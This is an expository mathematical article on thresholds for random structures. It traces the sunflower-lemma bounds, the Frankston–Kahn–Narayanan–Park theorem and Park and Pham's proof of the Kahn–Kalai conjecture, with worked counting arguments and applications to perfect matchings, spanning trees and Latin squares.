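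For almost sixty years, nobody removed the factor of roughly w^w, until Alweiss, Lovett and colleagues (2019) lowered the bound to (C·k³·log w·log log w)^w, where C is a constant, in *Improved bounds for the sunflower lemma*.

They first separate structure from randomness. They start with a family of more than a^(−w) sets of size w. If some group of elements lies in a larger share of the sets than an a-spread measure allows, they choose a largest such group, keep only the sets that contain it, and delete it from them. Because the group was as large as possible, the uniform distribution on the remaining sets is a-spread. Putting the group back turns any sunflower among these sets into a sunflower in the original family, so it is enough to find k disjoint sets in an a-spread family.

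To find them, colour every point at random with one of k colours. The points of each colour form a 1/k-random subset. If such a subset contains a set of the family with probability greater than 1 − 1/k, then with positive probability all k colour classes contain one, and those k sets are disjoint.

The sunflower problem is now a threshold problem, which is to find how small a must be for a random 1/k of the points to contain a set from an a-spread family. If density K·a·log w suffices, the answer is 1/(k log w), up to a constant. Talagrand's conjecture reduces to the same statement about random sets, that density K·a·log w suffices.

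### Shrinking the sets in rounds

Alweiss and colleagues reveal the random set in small portions. Let W be the first portion, with density p. A typical set S of the family has only about a fraction p of its points in W, so waiting for the random set to contain one particular S won't work. Instead, they switch from S to another set S′ of the family. The union S ∪ W may contain an S′ with far fewer points outside W, all of which belong to S.

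This happens, for example, in the family of all selections of one point per block from 1,000 blocks of 100 points, where a is 0.01. Let W also have density 0.01. A given selection S has about 990 of its 1,000 points outside W, but only about 366 of the blocks contain no point of W. Let S′ agree with S on those blocks and use points of W in all the others, so that only about 366 of its points are missing from W. A second round at the same density reduces this number to about 134, and after seven rounds roughly one point is missing. Seven rounds add up to a density of just under 0.07, and the true threshold found earlier was 0.070, so the logarithm in the threshold is the number of rounds in this example.

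In an arbitrary spread family, S′ cannot be chosen so freely. A pair (S, W) is *good* if some S′ inside S ∪ W has at most (1 − ε)w points outside W, for a small fixed ε, and *bad* otherwise. After each round, the proof replaces every S in a good pair with the part of its S′ outside W, and discards every S in a bad pair. The remaining sets have shrunk by at least a fraction ε.

This weakens the spread condition only slightly. If a new set contains some group of elements, so did the old set it replaced, so the number of sets containing any given group cannot rise, counting repeated sets as often as they occur. The total number of sets does fall, by the number thrown away. The argument works as long as bad pairs are rare.

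### Counting the bad pairs

Alweiss and colleagues show that bad pairs are rare by describing each of them with very little information, an idea they took from Alexander Razborov's proof of a theorem about Boolean circuits. If a short description identifies every bad pair, there cannot be many. Write H for the family and fix a rule that selects one member S′ inside any set that contains members of H. The following four pieces determine a bad pair (S, W):

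| Piece of the description | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| the union Z = S ∪ W | at most p^(−w) times the number of possible W |
| the part of S that lies in S′, the member selected inside Z | at most 2^w |
| which member of H containing that part is S | at most a^((1−ε)w) times the size of H |
| the part of S that lies in W | at most 2^w |

The saving is in the third row. All points of S′ outside W belong to S, and because the pair is bad there are more than (1 − ε)w of them. So S and S′ share more than (1 − ε)w points, and the spread condition leaves few candidates for S. Multiplying the rows and dividing by the number of all pairs shows that the share of bad pairs is at most

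(4·a^(1−ε)/p)^w.

This is tiny once p is well above 4a^(1−ε). But that threshold exceeds a by the factor 4a^(−ε), which grows as a shrinks. Alweiss and colleagues keep the factor bounded by letting ε decrease slowly, like 1/log log w. The sets then shrink more slowly, so the number of rounds rises from order log w to order log w·log log w, which produces the extra log log w in their bound.

### The theorem of Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park

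Two months after the sunflower result, Frankston and colleagues posted a proof of Talagrand's conjecture in its stronger form. Frankston and colleagues published it in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2021. For a universal constant K and every nontrivial increasing property F,

p_c(F) ≤ K · q_f(F) · log ℓ(F).

They found that the third row of the table overcounts. Let T be the shared part of S and S′, with t points. The row counts every member of H that contains T, but S must also lie inside Z, which the first row has already fixed. Z has density about p, so only about a share p^(w−t) of the members containing T should have their other w − t points in Z. If so, the third row falls to a^t·p^(w−t) times the size of H. Multiplying this by the p^(−w) of the first row leaves (a/p)^t, which is C^(−t) when p = C·a, so a constant C is now enough.

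For some pairs, however, Z contains far more members through T than average. Frankston and colleagues call a pair *pathological* if the number exceeds the average by a factor of more than C^(w/2), and treat the two kinds of pair separately. With ε = 0.1, bad pairs that are not pathological make up a share of at most (4·C^(−0.4))^w, by the improved description. They count the pathological pairs in the opposite order, choosing S first, then T, and only then the rest of Z. The average number of members through T inside Z is known, so by Markov's inequality very few choices of Z give a number so far above it. The share of pathological pairs is at most (16/√C)^w. For large C, the two shares together are below C^(−w/3).

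The rest of the proof is routine. Each round has density C·a and shrinks the sets to at most nine-tenths of their previous size. After m rounds, where m is about 10 ln ℓ, no set has more than √(log ℓ) points. A round succeeds if it discards at most a fraction 1/(2m) of the sets. If all the rounds succeed, more than half of the family survives, so the spread condition weakens by at most a factor of two.

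The rounds must stop while something is still missing, because C^(−w/3) is small only while w is large. When they stop, the remaining sets are small enough for a second-moment argument. Frankston and colleagues use Janson's inequality, which uses how often pairs of sets overlap to bound the probability that none of the sets appears. One last random portion, of density a·log ℓ, contains one of the remaining sets with probability close to 1. All the portions together have density of order a·log ℓ. Applying this to the measure that duality provides, with a = 2q_f(F), proves the theorem.

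This argument produces a factor of log ℓ for any spread family, even when nothing like coupon collecting occurs. For triangle factors, log ℓ is larger than necessary. Frankston and colleagues asked whether the logarithm in their proof somehow reflects the last uncovered vertices, but left the question open.

In a related setting they removed the logarithm altogether. Suppose every element of X has an independent random weight between 0 and 1. In an a-spread family of sets with at most ℓ elements, the lightest set very probably has total weight at most K·ℓ·a. The proof uses the same rounds but reveals the lightest elements first. Most of the final set comes from the early rounds, and later rounds supply fewer but heavier elements, so the weights add up like a geometric series. As a consequence, if n workers, n machines and n jobs are sorted into n teams with one of each, and every possible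 team has a random weight, the smallest possible total weight has an expected value of order 1/n. Alan Frieze and Gregory Sorkin had earlier proved an upper bound larger by a factor of log n.

Anup Rao also used the sharper count to lower the sunflower bound to (C·k·log(kw))^w. Bell, Chueluecha and Warnke refined this to (C·k·log w)^w, which *On set-like sunflower-free families of subspaces over finite fields* (2026) lists as the current record.

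This method can go no further. If each of w blocks has log₂ w points, the selections of one point from each block form a spread family of (log₂ w)^w sets, yet a random half of all the points misses some block, and so contains no selection, with probability about 63%. *Improved bounds for the sunflower lemma* contains an example built on this, and *Moonflowers and efficient code sparsification* (2026) concludes that any further progress needs a different approach. *Bounded VC-dimension implies the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture* (2026) settles a special case and describes the general conjecture as still open in September 2026. Bucić, He and Lee (2026) have since proved a weaker, related conjecture. In *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture*, they used polynomials to show that a collection of subsets of n points without a k-sunflower has at most 3·(2 − 1/(16k³))^n members.

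### Perfect matchings by spread

Applying the theorem only requires finding a measure with small spread. Kelly's lecture notes do this for perfect matchings in K_{n,n}, the graph with n vertices on the left, n on the right, and all n² edges between the two sides. A perfect matching pairs each left vertex with a different right vertex, so there are n! of them.

Choose a perfect matching M uniformly at random and fix any s edges. If two of them share a vertex, M cannot contain both. Otherwise, they settle the partners of s left vertices, and the remaining vertices have (n − s)! possible matchings. The probability that M contains all s edges is therefore

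(n − s)!/n! = 1/(n(n − 1)···(n − s + 1)).

The denominator is the product of the s largest numbers from 1 to n. Their geometric mean is at least that of all n numbers, which is (n!)^(1/n). This is at least n/e, because n^n/n! is a term in the series for e^n and so is at most e^n. The denominator is therefore at least (n/e)^s, and the probability is at most (e/n)^s. This means that the uniform measure on perfect matchings is (e/n)-spread.

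It follows that q_f is below e/n. Each perfect matching has n edges, so ℓ = n, and the theorem gives

p_c ≤ K · (e/n) · log n.

This matches the lower bound from isolated vertices. The upper bound carries over to ordinary random graphs, because a random graph on 2n vertices contains a random bipartite graph between any two halves of its vertices. Unlike Erdős and Rényi's proof, the spread calculation does not have to rule out other obstacles one by one.

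For n = 1,000, the expected number of perfect matchings is 1/2 at p ≈ 0.002705, so q is at least that large, while q_f is below e/1,000 ≈ 0.002718. No cover, weighted or not, can therefore give a lower bound on the threshold more than half a percent better than the one from counting perfect matchings. The threshold is about 0.008.

The theorem determines how thresholds grow with n, but the constant K is too large for it to help with their numerical values at sizes like n = 1,000. For that n, the proof uses 57 rounds, and its bound on pathological pairs is vacuous unless C is above 256. The total density would then be about 40, but a density cannot exceed 1.

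For Shamir's problem the calculation hardly changes. In a random perfect matching of n vertices into r-sets, a given r-set appears with probability 1 over (n − 1 choose r − 1), because it has to be the one that contains its first vertex. Given that it appears, n − r vertices remain, and the next r-set appears with probability 1 over (n − r − 1 choose r − 1). The probability of s given disjoint r-sets is again 1 divided by a product of s decreasing factors. By the same averaging, the uniform measure is a-spread with

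a ≈ (r − 1)! · (e/n)^(r−1),

which for triples is 2(e/n)². Here ℓ is n/r, so the threshold is at most of order n^(−r+1) log n. This is the upper bound of Johansson, Kahn and Vu.

Montgomery's theorem on spanning trees follows similarly, because a uniformly random copy of a tree with bounded degrees is (c/n)-spread for some constant c. Kelly's notes include the spread calculations for hypergraph matchings and for trees as exercises.

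The theorem also gave new results, including a bound for graphs H on n vertices in which no vertex has more than d neighbours. The threshold for containing such an H is at most about the threshold for splitting all n vertices into complete graphs on d + 1 vertices. For d = 2, the triangle factor, which splits the vertices into triangles, therefore has about the highest threshold. To obtain the precise bound, Frankston and colleagues used an existing theorem for the complete pieces of H and their own theorem only for the rest.

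### Why ordinary covers have no such dual

Every application of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture that Frankston and colleagues knew of followed just as easily from their theorem. The conjecture remained open because nobody had ruled out properties for which q_f is much larger than q. The proof by Frankston and colleagues begins with a spread measure, which is guaranteed to exist when there is no small weighted cover, but not when only small unweighted covers are ruled out.

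Pham (2024), in *A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture*, describes computing q as an integer linear program, in which each set is either in the cover or not, and q_f as the relaxation that allows fractional weights. The duality theorem depends on this relaxation. The average of two weighted covers is again a weighted cover, and its objective value is the average of theirs. The average of two different ordinary covers gives weight 1/2 to each set that belongs to only one of them, so it is not an ordinary cover. For integer programs, the minimum can be strictly larger than the maximum of the dual.

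The five-person committee already has this problem. At p = 0.38, the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in any ordinary cover is more than 1/2, but the weighted sum for the cover by pairs is only 0.481. If some distribution on the majorities contained each set S with probability at most 2p^|S|, the average total weight of the pairs inside a random majority would be at most twice 0.481, which is less than 1. But the pairs inside every majority have total weight at least 1. So no such distribution exists, even though no ordinary cover has a sum of 1/2 or less.

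In the committee example, raising p by less than 3% removes the discrepancy. In 2019 nobody knew how large an increase a general property might require. Talagrand had conjectured that a constant factor is always enough, and Frankston and colleagues considered this the most likely route to the full Kahn–Kalai conjecture. The first proof of Talagrand's conjecture came from OpenAI in October 2026, according to Fang and Wang's *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold* (2026). Without that result, a proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture could not use a spread measure or the bound in the third row of the table, which depends on one.

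## The Park–Pham proof of 2022, step by step

Kahn told Quanta Magazine that he had always thought the only way to prove the full Kahn–Kalai conjecture was through Talagrand's comparison of q_f(F) with q(F). Experts also tried and failed to extend the 2019 technique directly, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham Prove the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*. Park was a postdoc in Avi Wigderson's group at the institute in 2020–21, and he remembered her working on the conjecture "relentlessly".

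By early 2022 Park was at Stanford, where Pham was a doctoral student, and the two were working on a conjecture of Talagrand. It concerns the largest of a collection of random sums, in which each set can put different weights on its elements. Park and Pham (2022) explain in *On a conjecture of Talagrand on selector processes* that the changing weights forced them to choose very carefully which part of a set to carry over from one random round to the next. In March they realised that a much simpler version of this choice might settle the Kahn–Kalai conjecture. White (2022), in *Math Magic*, reports that they confirmed this in one night. "It was easy," Park told the magazine, laughing. They posted a six-page paper a week later.

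Kalai welcomed the proof on his blog within days. In *Amazing*, Kalai (2022) wrote that the search for a counterexample had only led him and Kahn to stronger conjectures, which they could not disprove either. Kahn told Quanta that some things people think are hopeless turn out to be "not even hard". Park and Pham submitted the paper to the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* that May, and it takes up nine pages of the 2024 volume.

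### The theorem for hypergraphs

A *hypergraph* on X is any collection of subsets of X, and these subsets are its *hyperedges*. The word "hyperedge" is confusing when X is the set of edges of a graph. In the matching problem, for example, an element of X is one possible edge, and a hyperedge is a whole perfect matching.

A hypergraph H is *ℓ-bounded* if no hyperedge has more than ℓ elements. The terms *cover* and *cost* mean the same as for a property, with the hyperedges of H in place of the property's members. With logarithms to base 2, Park and Pham prove the following:

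There is a constant L such that, if H is ℓ-bounded and every cover G of H satisfies Σ_{S∈G} p^|S| > 1/2, then a random subset of X with L·p·log ℓ·|X| elements contains a hyperedge of H with probability tending to 1 as ℓ grows.

To derive the Kahn–Kalai conjecture from the theorem, let H consist of the minimal members of F. A collection covers H exactly when it covers F, so for any q above q(F), the sum of q^|S| over the sets S in any cover of H is more than 1/2. By the theorem, a random set of m = L·q·log ℓ·|X| elements probably belongs to F. The threshold is defined using p-random subsets, whose size varies. When p = 2L·q·log ℓ, such a subset has 2m elements on average and rarely fewer than m. Since F is increasing, adding elements to a set in F keeps it in F, so the p-random subset probably belongs to F too.

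The size of a random subset stays close to its average only if the average is not tiny. Here q|X| is more than 1/2, because the single elements of X form a cover of total weight q|X|. The theorem gives a high probability only for large ℓ, but an ℓ-bounded hypergraph is also 100ℓ-bounded, so for small ℓ one can apply the theorem with a larger value of ℓ and absorb the difference into the constant K.

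By the contrapositive of the theorem, if a random set of this density often fails to contain a hyperedge, then H has a cover of cost at most 1/2. Kahn and Kalai had called finding such a cover the most obvious difficulty of their conjecture. Park and Pham build the cover from the random set, drawing the set in portions and tracking what the hyperedges still lack. If no hyperedge is completed, the missing parts form the cover.

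### Minimum fragments

Suppose W is the random set drawn so far. A hyperedge S still lacks the elements of S \ W, but, as in the 2019 argument, S ∪ W may contain another hyperedge S′ that lacks fewer. The *minimum fragment* T(S,W) is the smallest set S′ \ W among all hyperedges S′ contained in S ∪ W, with ties broken by any fixed rule. Such an S′ always exists, since it can be S itself.

Take the hyperedges {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,5,6}, and let W = {3,4}.

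| S | S ∪ W | Hyperedges inside S ∪ W | Their remainders | T(S,W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | {1,2,3,4} | {1,2,3} | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| {3,4,5} | {3,4,5} | {3,4,5} | {5} | {5} |
| {1,5,6} | {1,3,4,5,6} | {3,4,5} and {1,5,6} | {5} and {1,5,6} | {5} |

The hyperedge {1,5,6} has no element in W, but it contains 5, the only element of {3,4,5} missing from W. Its minimum fragment is therefore {5}, which comes from {3,4,5} rather than from {1,5,6} itself.

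The fragment T(S,W) is always a subset of S, because every element of S′ lies in S or in W, and the fragment contains only those outside W. The minimum fragments of all the hyperedges therefore form a cover of H. In the example, {1,2} and {5} cover all three hyperedges. If some fragment is empty, W contains a complete hyperedge, so every other fragment is empty too.

The proof also depends on the fact that, for a minimum fragment T, *every hyperedge inside W ∪ T contains all of T*. Suppose some hyperedge Ŝ inside W ∪ T lacked an element of T. Since T is a subset of S, Ŝ also lies inside S ∪ W, so it was one of the candidates for S′. But its remainder outside W would be a proper subset of T, which contradicts the choice of T as the smallest remainder.

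For S = {1,5,6}, the set W ∪ T is {3,4,5}. The only hyperedge inside it is {3,4,5}, which contains 5. The larger set S ∪ W has no such property. It contains both {3,4,5} and {1,5,6}, and S ∪ W and the hyperedge {3,4,5} alone do not determine which elements belong to S.

In the exposition *Kahn–Kalai conjecture* (April 2022), Filmus shows that the fragment T need not be the smallest remainder, as long as no other remainder is a proper subset of it. Removing any element of such a T from W ∪ T leaves a set that contains no hyperedge, so every hyperedge inside W ∪ T contains all of T.

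### Counting the large fragments

Let X have n elements, and let W be a random set of w = Lpn of them. Call a fragment *large* if it has at least 0.9ℓ elements. A large fragment means that W has brought little progress for that hyperedge. In the 2019 argument, Frankston and colleagues discarded the sets for which this happened, so they had to show that such sets were rare. Park and Pham put the large fragments into a cover instead, and they only have to show that it is cheap. Their key lemma is that

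the expected cost at p of all the large fragments is less than L^(−0.8ℓ).

The lemma holds for every ℓ-bounded hypergraph H. It requires neither a spread condition nor the assumption that H is not p-small.

Each fragment with exactly m elements has weight p^m, so the task is to count these fragments. Park and Pham count all pairs (W,T) where T is an m-element minimum fragment of some hyperedge relative to W. They do this by giving a procedure that identifies any such pair.

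| Step in identifying (W,T) | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| choose the union Z = W ∪ T | at most (Lp)^(−m) times the number of possible W |
| take a hyperedge Ŝ inside Z | 1 |
| choose T as a subset of Ŝ | at most 2^ℓ |

Since T and W are disjoint, Z has w + m elements. The number of sets of that size equals the number of sets of size w times the product of (n − w − j)/(w + j + 1) for j from 0 to m − 1. Each of these m factors is less than n/w = 1/(Lp), which gives the first row.

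The second row adds no factor to the count because one can fix in advance a rule that picks a hyperedge Ŝ inside every set that contains one. Z contains S′, the hyperedge that produced T. The rule may pick a different hyperedge, but every hyperedge inside Z contains all of T, so T is one of the at most 2^ℓ subsets of Ŝ. Z and T then determine W, which is Z \ T.

Multiplying the rows gives at most (Lp)^(−m)·2^ℓ fragments of size m for an average W. Each costs p^m, so their expected total cost is at most

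p^m · (Lp)^(−m) · 2^ℓ = 2^ℓ · L^(−m).

The powers of p cancel. Adding up the bounds for all m ≥ 0.9ℓ gives little more than the first term, 2^ℓ·L^(−0.9ℓ). If L is at least slightly above 2^10 = 1,024, then 2^ℓ is smaller than L^(0.1ℓ) by enough to cover the other terms, so the total is below L^(−0.8ℓ). For ℓ = 100 and L = 2,000, this bound is about 10^(−264).

The number of hyperedges does not appear in the table, even though H can have enormously many, because many hyperedges share a fragment. In the earlier example with 1,000 blocks of 100 points, the hyperedges are the 100^1000 ways to choose one point per block. If W has density 0.01, it misses about 366 blocks. The minimum fragment of a selection S is then its points in those blocks, so there are only about 100^366 different fragments.

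### Drawing the set in rounds

Given one portion W, Park and Pham use the large fragments to cover the hyperedges they come from, with small total weight. The remaining hyperedges have fragments with fewer than 0.9ℓ elements. Park and Pham take these fragments as the hyperedges of a new 0.9ℓ-bounded hypergraph and repeat the argument with a fresh portion.

Let H₀ be H, and let the size limit start at ℓ. Round i consists of three steps:

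1. Draw a random portion W_i of about Lpn elements from those not yet drawn.
2. Find the minimum fragment of every hyperedge of H_(i−1) relative to W_i.
3. Put the fragments with at least 0.9 times the current limit of elements into a collection U. The other fragments form H_i, and the limit falls by a factor of 0.9.

The limit drops below 1 after about 6.6·log ℓ rounds, or 66 rounds when ℓ is 1,000. Only the empty set has fewer than one element, so the last hypergraph either has no hyperedges or has the empty set as its only hyperedge.

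If the empty set is left as a hyperedge, then W, the union of all the portions, contains a hyperedge of H. Each hyperedge of H_i is the remainder S′ \ W_i of some hyperedge S′ of H_(i−1), so adding W_i to it gives a set that contains S′. Adding the earlier portions in the same way gives a set that contains a hyperedge of H. If the starting hyperedge is the empty set, this set consists only of elements from the portions, so it lies in W.

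If no hyperedges are left after the last round, U covers H. For any hyperedge S of H, each round produces a fragment that is a subset of the previous one, starting from S. Since no hyperedge is left at the end, the fragment must have been large in some round and gone into U. That fragment is a subset of S, so it covers S.

In the example with six elements, the first portion {3,4} leaves the fragments {1,2} and {5}. Suppose the next portion is {1}, which reduces them to {2} and {5}. A later portion that includes 5 completes the hyperedge {3,4,5}, and one that includes 2 completes {1,2,3}. If the later portions include neither, {2} and {5} end up in U once the size limit is close to 1. These two sets cover all three original hyperedges, and the sum of p^|S| over them is 2p.

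Only this step of the proof uses the assumption that every cover of H has cost greater than 1/2. If W contains no hyperedge, then U is a cover, so its cost is greater than 1/2. Applying the key lemma in each round gives an upper bound e on the expected cost of U. By Markov's inequality, the cost of U is greater than 1/2 with probability at most 2e, so the probability that W contains no hyperedge is also at most 2e.

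The block example shows both outcomes. Take p = 0.01, where every cover costs more than 1/2 because q is below 0.01. As long as each round hits enough new blocks, all fragments are small and U remains empty. If some round leaves too many blocks unhit, say k, then every fragment is a selection of one point from each of these k blocks, and all such selections go into U. There are 100^k of them, and each costs 0.01^k, so the total cost is exactly 1. U therefore costs 0 if the search succeeds and 1 if it fails, and its expected cost is the probability of failure. When k = 1, U consists of the 100 points of the missed block, which is analogous to covering the perfect matchings by the edges at one vertex.

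### The last rounds

The bound L^(−0.8ℓ) is tiny when the size limit is large, but it weakens as the limit falls. So nearly all the risk of failure comes in the last few rounds, when the fragments have only a few elements.

A cleaner version of the calculation by Bell (2022), in *The Park–Pham Theorem with Optimal Convergence Rate*, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Bell halves the limit in each round, so that a fragment counts as large if its size is more than half the current limit, and takes L = 8. Bell also counts only the m-element subsets of Ŝ instead of all its subsets. The expected cost of the m-element fragments is then less than 8^(−m) times the number of ways to choose m elements from a set as large as the current limit. For ℓ = 1,000 there are ten rounds. The table gives the first and the last five:

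| Round | Size limit | Sizes of fragments that go into U | Expected cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 501 to 1,000 | 10^(−152) |
| 6 | 31 | 16 to 31 | 0.000002 |
| 7 | 15 | 8 to 15 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 to 7 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

The total is about 0.18, so the search fails with probability at most 37%. For any ℓ, Bell shows that the total stays below 1/4, which makes failure less likely than success. This proves the Kahn–Kalai conjecture in the explicit form

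p_c(F) ≤ 8 · q(F) · log(2ℓ(F)).

*A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture* (2023) also uses halving rounds, in a setting where each element of X has its own probability. It also lets the portion size vary from round to round.

Bell's constant is small enough to give a threshold bound below 1 for graphs of moderate size. For perfect matchings between two sets of 1,000 vertices, q is below 0.00272 and ℓ is 1,000, so the threshold is at most 0.24. This is about 30 times the true value, but the constants in the 2019 proof gave no bound below 1. The bound from Park and Pham's original calculation, with a shrinking factor of 0.9 and L above 1,000, would also exceed 1, though they did not try to optimise the constants.

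A failure probability below 1/2 is enough to locate the threshold, but Park and Pham prove that it tends to 0 as ℓ grows. This would not follow from the sum if the portions had constant size, because the last round would always contribute about the same amount. They therefore enlarge the portions near the end by a factor of √(log ℓ). There are on the order of √(log ℓ) of these larger portions, so together they add a density of order p·log ℓ, the same order as the ordinary portions.

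For ℓ = 1,000, the last nine of the 66 rounds have portions about 3.2 times as large as the others. This raises the total density from 66 ordinary portions to about 85. The failure probability is then at most of order (log ℓ)^(−c) for some constant c > 0, which tends to 0 very slowly as ℓ grows.

### Where the logarithm enters

Each round adds a density of order p and shrinks the fragments by a constant factor, so reducing them from ℓ elements to none takes a number of rounds proportional to log ℓ. This number of rounds is the only source of the logarithm in the theorem.

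One might hope to save the logarithm by drawing a single larger portion and putting every nonempty fragment into U. The same count then bounds the expected cost by

(1 + 1/L)^ℓ − 1,

which is below 1/4 only if L is at least about 4.5ℓ. A single portion therefore gives a factor of ℓ instead of log ℓ. The trouble comes from the small fragments. A hyperedge with 1,000 elements has 1,000 one-element subsets, so the bound on the expected cost of the one-element fragments is 1,000/L. In Bell's version, one-element fragments go into U only after the limit has fallen to 1. At that point Ŝ has a single element, and the bound is 1/L.

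The shrinking factor can be chosen to make the constant as small as possible. Suppose each round reduces the limit to a fraction δ of its previous value. To outweigh the 2^ℓ choices of T, L^(δℓ) has to be larger than 2^ℓ, which means that L must exceed 2^(1/δ). The number of rounds is log ℓ divided by log(1/δ). For large ℓ, the total density is therefore about

2^(1/δ)/log(1/δ) · p · log ℓ.

With δ = 0.9 the constant is about 14, and with δ = 1/2 it is 4. Tran and Vu (2023), in *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, found that the constant is smallest, about 3.998, at δ ≈ 0.49. They believe this is the best constant the method can give. The block example shows that no constant below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 would work, so the best possible constant is between ln 2 and about 3.998.

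Tran and Vu also replaced the analysis of the rounds with an induction on ℓ, which shortens the proof of the main theorem to about a page. After choosing one portion of the random set, they set aside the large fragments. Any cover of the remaining fragments, together with the large fragments, covers H. The minimum weight of a cover of the remaining fragments must therefore be almost as large as that of a cover of H. The remaining fragments have a smaller upper bound on their size, so by the induction hypothesis a further random set probably contains one of them.

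### What Park and Pham no longer needed

Park and Pham kept the rounds and the short descriptions from the 2019 arguments. Their main change was to describe W together with the fragment T instead of the whole set S.

A hyperedge chosen inside W ∪ S might not contain all of S, so the earlier proofs needed the spread condition to limit the candidates for S. In Park and Pham's count, the chosen hyperedge contains all of T, so listing that hyperedge's subsets is enough to limit the candidates for T.

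Because the proof does not use spread, it also does not need linear programming duality, which is not available for ordinary covers. Park and Pham assume only that H has no low-weight cover, and they contradict this directly by building one.

Park and Pham also don't need to divide pairs into pathological and ordinary ones, since they never count how many hyperedges contain a given set. They note that replacing W ∪ S by W ∪ T in the 2019 proof would remove the pathological case there too. They don't have to check after each round that enough sets survive to keep the family spread, since a hyperedge that leaves the process has a fragment in U. At the end, they need no separate second-moment argument for small sets, because the rounds continue until the size limit is below 1.

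Since q(F) ≤ q_f(F), the new theorem contains the 2019 theorem as a special case. It also gives a first general comparison between the two expectation thresholds. Because q_f(F) ≤ p_c(F), the theorem implies that q_f(F) ≤ K·q(F)·log ℓ(F). Talagrand's conjecture would require removing this logarithm, which the argument does not do.

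## Using and sharpening the theorem since 2022

Park and Pham's theorem reduces finding a threshold, up to a logarithmic factor, to calculating q(F). One good cover gives a lower bound on q(F), but an upper bound requires ruling out every low-weight cover. Perkins calls solving the integer program for this, with one variable for each subset of X, "somewhat formidable". In *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications* (2026), De Silva and Gao give the same reason why q is still hard to estimate now that the conjecture is proved.

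Most users therefore go back to the fractional theorem of 2019. One well-chosen spread measure rules out all the cheap covers together. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Take X to be the set of elements that may be present, such as the possible edges of a graph.
2. Prove a lower bound by finding an obstacle, which is often a vertex that no part of the structure can cover.
3. Find a way to choose one of the structures at random so that any s given elements all belong to it with probability at most a^s.
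4. Conclude that the threshold is at most K·a·log ℓ.

The third step is usually the hard one, and it no longer involves a random graph. *On Kotzig's conjecture in random graphs* (2025) takes this approach, which it describes as turning a probabilistic problem into an "extremal" one. The paper needs only the fractional theorem.

### Spanning trees, one at a time and all at once

Let T be a tree on all n vertices in which each vertex has at most Δ neighbours. Place T on the n vertices uniformly at random, and fix s edges that the copy should contain. If these edges contain a cycle, no copy of T contains them all. Otherwise they form c connected pieces with s + c vertices in total.

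To count the ways in which T can cover the pieces, start with one vertex in each piece. At most n vertices of T could land on it. Every further vertex of the piece must come from a neighbour, in T, of a vertex already chosen, which leaves at most Δ options. So there are at most n^c·Δ^s ways to choose which vertices of T land on the pieces. A random placement agrees with any one of these choices with probability (n − s − c)!/n!, which is at most (e/n)^(s+c). Multiplying the two bounds, and using c ≤ s, gives a probability of at most

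(e²Δ/n)^s.

The random copy is therefore (e²Δ/n)-spread, and the threshold is at most of order (log n)/n for fixed Δ. Isolated vertices give a lower bound of the same order. Kelly states a version for any graph H with bounded degrees, where a random copy is C·n^(−1/m)-spread. Here m is the maximum of e(F)/(v(F) − 1) over all subgraphs F of H with at least two vertices, where e(F) and v(F) are the numbers of edges and vertices in F. A tree has m = 1, and a triangle factor has m = 3/2.

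In 2019 Montgomery proved the stronger result that for every Δ there is a constant C such that, at p = C(ln n)/n, a single random graph very probably contains *every* spanning tree with maximum degree at most Δ. The spread argument handles one tree at a time, and adding up the failure probabilities does not extend it to all trees at once. A given vertex is isolated with probability about n^(−C), so each tree is missing with at least that probability, while the number of trees grows exponentially with n once Δ is at least 3. The sum therefore gives no useful bound, even though most of the failures coincide, since one isolated vertex rules out every tree. A proof has to find properties of the random graph that work for all the trees at once.

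Montgomery's constant depends on Δ, as does the one from the spread argument. Montgomery asked whether this dependence is necessary, and Cohen Antonir, Lichev and Zhukovskii (2026), in *Universality in random graphs via optimal linking systems*, proved that one constant works for every fixed Δ. If a tree has many leaves, they embed the rest of it and then attach the leaves. A tree with few leaves must contain many long stretches where each vertex has only two neighbours. They remove these stretches, embed what is left, and then join prescribed pairs of vertices by disjoint paths that use up all the remaining vertices.

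This last task uses the fractional theorem, but not directly, because near p = (ln n)/n the family of all suitable path systems is not spread enough. Cohen Antonir and colleagues first show that the random graph contains many beginnings for these paths. They then find a large subfamily of them whose missing remainders are sufficiently spread, and apply the theorem to those remainders. They conjecture that any constant above 1 is enough for all the trees at once.

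### Latin squares and Steiner triple systems

The tree problem had been solved before the spread method arrived, but almost nothing was known about the corresponding problem for Latin squares. A *Latin square* of order n is an n × n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. Each cell can be given its own random list of allowed symbols, with each symbol included independently with probability p. In 2006 Anders Johansson asked how large p must be for there likely to be a Latin square that obeys all the lists. According to Perkins, the best upper bound on this p before the fractional theorem was a constant slightly below 1.

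The lower bound comes from the usual obstacles. A cell may have an empty list, or a symbol may be absent from every list in some row or column. There are 3n² possible obstacles, each occurring with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 100 × 100 grid, the expected number that occur falls to 1 at p ≈ 0.098, when a list has about ten symbols on average. For general n, this happens at p of order (log n)/n, which Luria and Simkin conjectured to be the order of the threshold.

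A matching upper bound would follow from an O(1/n)-spread distribution on Latin squares. The uniform distribution is the natural candidate, but nobody can analyse it. The probability that a random Latin square has s given entries is the number of Latin squares with those entries divided by the number of all Latin squares. The total is known to be ((1 + o(1))·n/e²)^(n²), but the error factor (1 + o(1))^(n²) can be enormous, while the desired ratio is only about n^(−s). Kelly describes the spread of the uniform distribution as "wide open".

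So the proofs build other distributions, which need not be uniform as long as they are spread. Sah, Sawhney and Simkin did this first and bounded the threshold above by e^(C(log n)^(3/4))/n. Kang, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Thresholds for Latin squares and Steiner triple systems*, lowered the bound to order (log n)²/n, which is within a logarithmic factor of the conjectured threshold.

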